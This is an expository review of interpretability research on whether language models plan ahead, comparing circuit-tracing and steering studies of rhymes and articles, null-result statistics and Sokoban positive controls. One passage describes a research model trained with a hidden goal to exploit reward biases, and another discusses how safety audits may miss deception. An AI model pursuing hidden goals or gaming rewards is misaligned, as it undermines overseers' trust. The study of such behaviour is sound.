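A probe can succeed here because the beginning of a story makes some animals more likely than others. If the story is set at a pond, for example, the activity at the end of the prompt may contain enough information about the pond to predict a frog, even if the model chooses the frog later by attending to the first sentence again. The models' wording also suggests that they chose the animal late. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals, so they don't indicate that it had already chosen a fox.

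A failed replacement at one position doesn't prove that the information there is useless, because the model may have a second copy. In Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked only one, but not when they blocked both. This result also bears on Ma and Rui's doubt that the model reads the rhyme from the newline unless someone inserts a different one. Maar and colleagues inserted nothing, and the newline was apparently enough when the last word wasn't available.

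### Why small models plan on one measure and not on another

The two studies that tested the choice between "a" and "an" measured success differently. Hanna and Ameisen checked whether "an" was the most probable next word. Maar and colleagues sampled answers and checked whether steering made "an" more common. In an invented example, a small model's representation of "elephant" raises the probability of "an" from 10 to 30 percent. This counts as planning by Maar and colleagues' measure, because the noun influenced the article, but not by Hanna and Ameisen's, because "a" is still more probable.

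The prompts also differed. Maar and colleagues began each prompt with two answered questions, one using "a" in the answer and one using "an", and kept only questions that small models could usually answer. Hanna and Ameisen gave a single example before each sentence. Their smallest models may have needed more help to show an ability they had in a weak form.

The two groups tested couplets differently. Maar and colleagues hid the first line and asked whether the wording of the second favors its rhyme more than expected by chance. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the steered wording favors the new rhyme more than the original wording does, while steering was already pushing the model toward that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass, because a model that can get the rhyme from the end of the first line relies less on the words in between. Slight preparation could therefore show up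 in the first test but not in the second. Both sets of results are consistent with small models preparing slightly for their rhymes.

Treating the end of the first line as a planning site is also problematic, because a model that has just read "night" has to represent the sound "-ight" whether or not it is planning. An improvising model would need the same representation to choose a rhyme at the last moment. Getting a new rhyme by steering this sound therefore shows that the model can rhyme, but not that it has represented anything about the future. In small models, nearly all the evidence for planning comes from changes to the words between the end of the first line and the rhyme.

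A model could pass every rhyme-family test by storing only a sound, so to find a plan for a particular word, researchers have to compare words that rhyme with each other. Maar and colleagues tested this on one prompt by steering toward either "night" or "light" at the newline. Steering changed the chance of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B. They found this much less effective than steering between rhyme families, and suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. One prompt is weak evidence, but this test is the closest match in these studies to the choice between "rabbit" and "habit".

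The studies also disagree on instruction tuning, which raised most of the planning scores in Maar and colleagues' study but had mixed effects in Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while only instruction-tuned models became good at choosing "is". They attribute the difference to training data, since the "an" prompts describe professions and resemble ordinary text, while the "is" prompts are subtraction problems and resemble the mathematics that instruction tuning emphasizes. If they are right, instruction tuning changes which tasks a model plans on more than its general ability to plan.

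### Planning late in the line

Although the two studies reached different conclusions about planning, both found that the rhyme has most of its influence late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen defined near-end features as those usually active two to four tokens before a line break. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that account for much of the steering effect. These heads attend to the end of the first line and the newline throughout the second line, but they make a large difference only at certain positions, usually toward the end. In four couplets they examined closely, setting only these two heads to the activity they have under steering reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect on the next word.

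The examples follow the same pattern. One line from Gemma2 9B began "Soaring above" and ended "where true joy will sing". Steering toward "-ight" kept the first two words and changed the rest of the line to "bathed in a golden light".

The carrot couplet is more similar to this than one might expect. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Claude's line still began "His hunger was" and changed only from the fourth of its seven words onward. In both Claude and the open models, the rhyme may therefore have little effect on the first half of a line. Claude differs in that features for particular words, not just a sound, were active on the newline, and steering them affected a word three places before the ending.

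A plan that takes effect late can still be a plan, since the definitions don't set a minimum distance. But "in the night" requires much less preparation than a whole line about a starving rabbit, and counting them as equivalent would make a tally of planning cases nearly meaningless.

### The same behavior without the same features

Prompts that show planning may not all involve the same mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 has no single circuit for planning. The tasks share a general pattern in which features for a planned word activate other features that adjust the wording. But those other features differ from task to task, and a model can have the ones for articles and lack the ones for couplets. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the heads that carry rhymes in their model do little when it answers questions, and that another head seems to be important there.

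Hanna and Ameisen explain this by how much learning each task helps a model in training. Choosing between "a" and "an" comes up constantly in English, so a model gains a lot by learning it, while rhyming verse is rare. They also mention that ordinary training reduces the pressure to plan, because the model always receives the correct preceding text. If it fails to predict "an", it still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant". A model trained on text it writes itself would have to continue from its own mistakes, which might reward planning more.

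Even within couplets, the two studies mostly show different features filling the same role. Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a rhyme feature if at least seven of the ten tokens that activate it most start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. Different features meet this rule on different couplets, and a single rhyme can involve several, such as one for the vowel in "stayed" and another for the final "d". They say the rule misses many rhyme features. They don't report how many of the graphs contained each part of the circuit, so we know that the pattern is common in the larger models but not how common.

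The best evidence that one feature recurs across prompts comes from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma2 9B, in which Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words ending in "-ight". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was also systematically active on the newline before the line that had to rhyme, but not on the newline after the couplet. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active on the newline, which is consistent with the failure of steering at the newline in that model. The work on Claude includes no such count across prompts, although the Gemma feature represents a sound rather than a planned word.

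### Newer Claude models

Frontier models are larger than any of these open models, so the trend with size suggests that they might plan more. As of October 2026, however, no published work appears to trace a planned rhyme through an attribution graph in a frontier model newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The closest evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic paper that introduces a different method, the Jacobian lens. This method lists the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later.

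The lens depends on how a small change in activity at one position affects the model's final layer at that position and all later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 varied texts:

J = average of ∂(final activity at position t′) ÷ ∂(activity at position t), for all t′ ≥ t

Each layer has its own J. Multiplying a layer's activity by its J, then scoring the result against the vocabulary in the usual way, gives a ranked list of words. A direction might lead to "rabbit" on one prompt by coincidence, so the lens uses averaging to pick out directions that make the word more likely across many contexts. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the set of activity patterns they can build from a few of these directions.

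Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that Claude picks a rhyme word ahead of time and that the word is present in the J-space at the start of the line. When the researchers swapped it for another word, the whole line changed. This supports the claims that the model represents the rhyme word and uses it, and probably also that the word shapes those that come before it in the line. The summary doesn't include the number of couplets, the version of Claude that wrote them, or a test of whether the new wording suited the new ending. The paper's introductory examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

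The swap avoids two weaknesses of the original steering experiments. It doesn't depend on a transcoder, so the planned word can't be an artifact of how a transcoder divides up the model's computation. It also exchanges the strengths of the two words instead of raising one to several times its normal level. If "rabbit" had a strength of 5 and "fox" 0.2, the swap would give "fox" 5 and "rabbit" 0.2. But the lens doesn't show how the model arrived at the word or how the word affects the rest of the line. In its basic form, it also finds only words that are single tokens.

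A word can appear in the J-space without the model planning to say it. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears there, although Claude answers "8" without writing "spider". Similarly, "rabbit" at the newline could be a topic suggested by "carrot" rather than a planned rhyme, so swapping it for another word is a more important test than finding it there. The swap would be most convincing with two words that fit the subject equally well but only one of which rhymes.

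Anthropic also reports that when researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently but became worse at rhyming poetry than a much smaller, intact model. This shows that rhyming depends on the J-space in some way, but not that Claude plans its rhymes. The researchers removed the contents at every position, including the one where the last word is due, so a model that chose its rhymes at the last moment could also lose the ability. Removing the contents only at the newline, on a random sample of couplets, would show how often the model relies on a word it chose before the line began. Anthropic has released code for the lens and a demonstration on open models, so other researchers could run this test on Gemma-3-27B.

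## What does it mean when tracing finds no plan?

Nainani and colleagues found no plan for "habit" in Gemma 2 2B, and Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in Claude for only about half of the poems they investigated. When researchers find no plan, the model may have improvised, or they may have missed its plan. The strength of such a null result as evidence against planning depends on the method's sensitivity, the probability that it detects planning when planning occurs.

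### How researchers can miss a real plan

The transcoder may have no feature for the planned word. In Hanna and Ameisen's subtraction task, the model chooses "is" or "are" before it gives a number. Features for an upcoming 1 were the most common, followed by features for 2 and 3, then those for higher numbers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models lack special representations of higher numbers or the transcoders fail to capture them. They also found no feature for the expected noun in some sentences about professions and objects. When a feature is missing, features for broader concepts may capture part of the word's representation. The rest ends up in an error node, and the graph shows its influence but not its meaning.

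Tracing can also miss a plan that attention heads carry. In Gemma-3-27B, the one model in Ma and Rui's study that takes its rhyme from the newline, attention heads bring the rhyme there. When Ma and Rui replaced MLP outputs at the newline with those from a couplet with another rhyme, the model never adopted the new rhyme, however many MLPs they replaced. Researchers who examine only MLP outputs, as Nainani and colleagues did, could therefore find nothing at a position that the model depends on. An attribution graph could also miss the newline's role, because each edge adds up whole chains of attention heads. A rhyme that moves from the first line to the newline and then to the last word could appear as a single edge, with no node at the newline. The graph also holds attention fixed, so it leaves out any plan that works by changing where the model attends.

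A plan may also consist of many parts that each do little on their own. If Ma and Rui had tested the attention heads in Gemma-3-27B one at a time instead of five together, they would have reported a null result.

Researchers can also miss a plan by looking in the wrong place. Maar and colleagues found that models differ in whether they use the newline. A study that checks only the newline, because Claude's planned words were there, could miss a plan stored elsewhere in another model.

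Tracing may also miss a plan if the model plans a concept and researchers look for a word. In Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish task, some features for the upcoming noun respond to the English word. For the prompt "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The marine animal with eight tentacles is"), a search limited to features for "pulpo" could overlook one for "octopus".

Finally, the tests for a plan may be too strict. A weak plan can fail either of Nainani and colleagues' criteria, and Hanna and Ameisen's rule for identifying rhyme features excludes many rhyme features.

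### The case for improvisation

When tracing finds no plan, the simpler explanation is that the model improvised. A model can rhyme well by using the first line to choose the last word only when it reaches that word, so a good couplet doesn't prove that the model planned ahead.

The best evidence for improvisation is an account of how the model wrote the line without a plan. Hanna and Ameisen have part of such an account for Qwen-3, a circuit that retrieves the rhyme late in the second line. Because this circuit explains where the rhyme came from, it is stronger evidence against an early plan than failing to find one would be, though it doesn't rule out a weaker plan working in parallel. The evidence is weaker for the carrot couplet in Gemma 2 2B, and Nainani and colleagues treat improvisation there only as a working hypothesis.

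### Prevalence and sensitivity

If a method never reports a plan that isn't there, then on average

observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity

where prevalence is the share of prompts on which the model really plans. An observed rate of one half fits a model that plans every poem, studied with a method that detects half of its plans. It fits equally well a model that plans half of its poems, studied with a method that misses nothing. Lindsey and colleagues suggest both kinds of explanation for their own figure. Examining more poems would make the observed rate more precise, but it wouldn't separate the two factors.

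False positives add a second term:

observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

If tracing finds a plan in 90 percent of the cases where the model has one, and wrongly reports a plan in 5 percent of the cases where it doesn't, then finding plans in half of all cases implies that the model plans in (0.5 − 0.05) ÷ (0.9 − 0.05), or about 53 percent, of them.

The same quantities determine what to conclude from a null result on one line of verse. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the model planned the line or improvised it, and that the false-positive rate is again 0.05. Imagine 200 such lines, 100 planned and 100 improvised. The method finds nothing in 95 of the improvised lines. If its sensitivity is 0.5, it also finds nothing in 50 of the planned ones, so 50 of the 145 null results come from planned lines. The probability that the model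 planned has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.34. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the method misses only 10 planned lines, and the probability falls to 10 ÷ 105, or about 0.10. In general,

P(planned, given a null result) = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the prior probability of planning, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate.

| Sensitivity | Prevalence implied by an observed rate of 50%, ignoring false positives | Probability of planning after one null result (prior 0.5, false-positive rate 0.05) |
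|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 83% | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 67% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0 |

All these inputs are illustrative. No published study appears to have measured the sensitivity of circuit tracing for planning. The closest figure is the 97 percent that Patel and colleagues report for questions about state capitals, where they knew in advance which step to look for.

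Under the same assumptions, a positive result is much more informative. Even with a sensitivity of 0.5, the method would report a plan in 50 of the planned lines and 5 of the improvised ones, so about 91 percent of the reported plans would be real. A single well-tested couplet can therefore support the claim that a model plans, while a single null result is only weak evidence against it.

Several null results would be much stronger evidence than one, but only if the method's failures to detect plans are independent. Suppose a model plans either every couplet or none, and we again give each hypothesis a prior probability of 0.5. With a sensitivity of 0.5, five independent null results would reduce the probability that it plans to about 0.04. But if the transcoder has no features for rhyme words, the method will miss the plan in all five couplets. The five results would then be little stronger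 evidence than one, and the probability would stay near 0.34.

How likely tracing is to detect a plan also depends on the kind of plan. The same null result could make it unlikely that the model planned the token "habit" while barely changing the probability that it planned for any word ending in "-abit".

Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about null results in safety audits, which would look for deception, hidden goals and other worrying reasoning. They think it very likely that their method would miss important computation. In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, they expect that failing to find problems would provide only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. They are discussing safety-relevant computation in general, not planned rhymes, and they don't quantify the update. In the example above, a sensitivity of 0.25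 would lower the probability of a plan from 0.5 to 0.44, which most people would call modest.

### What would make a null result informative?

The most direct remedy is a positive control, a case in which researchers already know that the model plans. Researchers can run the method on many such cases and estimate its sensitivity from how often it finds the plan. Showing with 95 percent confidence that sensitivity is at least 0.9 takes at least 29 cases, and with only 29 the method must find the plan in every one.

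Ma and Rui's experiments include a limited control of this kind. In Gemma-3-12B, replacing the activity at the newline never produced the new rhyme, but replacing the activity on the last word of the first line produced it in 90 percent of samples. The method can evidently detect the use of rhyme information in that model, so the null result at the newline is some evidence against a plan there. In Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the last word's activity almost never worked either, so the null result at the newline is only weak evidence.

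The margin of error on a null result should also reflect how many independent cases were tested. For the newline in Gemma-3-12B, Ma and Rui report an interval of 0 to 4 percent, based on 100 samples, but those samples came from only five pairs of prompts. If the model either uses the newline on a given pair or doesn't, five failures out of five rule out only rates above about 45 percent. They also computed intervals by resampling the five pairs, which is usually a good way to account for this, but here the interval is 0 to 0 because resampling five zeros can only produce zero.

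A second method helps if it has different weaknesses. In the running example, null results from two independent methods, each with a sensitivity of 0.5, would lower the probability of planning to about 0.22. If both methods always missed the same plans, the probability would remain at 0.34. Ma and Rui used steering vectors to repeat their comparison and saw the same pattern in the largest model of each family. This makes an error in either procedure less likely. But both procedures change the same vector at the same position, so they miss most of the same plans. Combining one of them with a test of the model's wording would provide more independent evidence.

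Intervening at every position protects against looking in the wrong place. Ma and Rui swept six positions around the line break and found, for example, that intervening at the comma before the newline has almost no effect in Gemma-3-27B. Testing one position at a time can still miss a plan when the model has a second copy of the rhyme, as Gemma-3-27B seems to, so researchers also need to test combinations of positions.

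### Networks that play Sokoban

The most thorough positive controls come from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one sits on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Several groups have studied a type of network called a DRC, which learns the game from rewards alone and has no built-in simulation of it. The network performs several rounds of computation before each move.

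Before anyone looked inside DRCs, their behavior suggested that they plan. They solve difficult levels, and they do better with extra time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six extra steps of computation at the start raise the success rate by 4.7 percent. This isn't proof of planning, because learned rules of thumb could produce similar behavior.

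Bush, Chung and colleagues therefore tested one of these networks in three stages in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They first trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, whether and in which direction the player would later step onto it or push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had worked out much of the answer. The researchers then watched the network extend the predicted routes from boxes and targets and abandon routes that turned out to be blocked. Finally, they altered the represented routes, which changed what the network did. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation, which links the internal evidence to the behavior.

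Even with a plan this well established, some tests fail more often than they succeed. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy, but when they edited the representation to redirect a box, the box moved as intended only 49 percent of the time on average. The network often did not make pushes that would trap the box. In most cases, if the researchers stopped intervening, it also formed a better plan and followed that. If "rabbit" were removed, a language model might likewise choose the same ending again, and researchers could wrongly conclude that "rabbit" had played no part.

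The choice of tool also made a large difference. Interventions using a probe for the player's own movements worked at most 21 percent of the time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same network and found that individual channels, which are grids of activity with one value per square, represent future moves directly. Intervening on the channels for the player's movements worked 53 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 53 percent figure understates the channels' role, because the test included moments when the player was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when the player isn't.

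The later study also revised an earlier null result. In 2024, the researchers had found no sign that the network holds several plans at once and compares their value, and they reported with low confidence that it doesn't search this way. In 2025, they described levels on which two routes are active together until the stronger suppresses the weaker. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The strength of a route works somewhat like a value, but unlike the game's reward, it doesn't decrease as the route gets longer, so a probe for expected reward might have missed it.

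We can't use these results to estimate how often circuit tracing would detect a plan in a language model that has one. The network has 1.29 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Gemma 2 2B. Its internal grid matches the board, so researchers know where to look for a move, and each move is in one of only four directions. In a language model, by contrast, a planned word could be any of tens of thousands of tokens at any position. The researchers also used probes and channels, not the transcoders and attribution graphs used in circuit tracing.

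The 2025 study's experimental design transfers better than its numbers. The researchers examined all 96 channels and classified 59 of them as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. The smaller drop limits how much of the plan those 37 channels could have carried. Studies of planned rhymes have no comparable inventory of components. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

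Some language model behaviors can serve as partial controls. When a model reliably writes "an" before "accountant", information about the noun has probably influenced the article, so a trace that finds no feature for the noun has probably missed it. Counting how many of the correct "an" cases in Hanna and Ameisen's sentences had such a feature could give an estimate of tracing's sensitivity. The estimate would be rough, because a model could also learn to associate certain descriptions directly with "an".

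Researchers can be more certain what to look for when a known goal has been trained into a model. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a hidden goal that had learned to exploit certain biases, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the path from the features for these biases was weak compared with other routes to the same word, but steering against the features changed the answer to "vegetables". A known influence can therefore look minor in a graph and still decide the output.

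A closer control for verse would be a model trained to begin each line with a word that depends on the line's last word, such as the number of letters in it. The prompt would fix the last word with a riddle, so that the model couldn't choose a first word and then find a last word to match. If the model succeeded well above chance, it would have needed information about the last word before it began the line. Researchers could then count how often tracing finds that information.

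### Can anything count against a hidden plan?

A skeptic can object that this reasoning protects the claim that the model plans from any evidence. If a search finds no plan, the plan might be in an error node. If a better transcoder finds nothing there, attention might carry the plan, or the model might keep it at another position. If someone accepts every such explanation without testing it, no result can count against the claim, so it no longer predicts anything.

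The objection holds for plans that no method could detect. Every method has zero sensitivity to them by definition, so a null result can't make them less probable. No positive result can support them either, so belief in them depends entirely on the prior.

Nainani and colleagues try to avoid this by giving a definition they call falsifiable and listing the working assumptions behind it. One assumption is that when a model plans a later word while writing the next one, the circuit for the next word contains features related to the later word. A null result then counts against planning as they define it, and a critic has to show which assumption fails. Most of the excuses can be tested. A larger transcoder can shrink the error nodes, and a sweep can check other positions. An excuse is a reason to doubt the null result if it survives its test, but it deserves much less weight if nobody has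 tested it.

The definitions of planning also allow a test that doesn't require finding the plan's representation. A plan has to shape the words before its target, so it should affect the text wherever the model stores it. Ma and Rui's pairs of prompts have first lines ending in words with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain". Researchers could have the model write many second lines for each version, without intervening on it, and compare the wording before the last word. A difference wouldn't prove planning, because the slight change in meaning could also cause it. But if the model rhymed correctly and its earlier words were equally likely after either ending, over enough pairs to detect a small difference, then no plan for the rhyme could be shaping those words on those prompts, whether in an error node, in attention or anywhere else.
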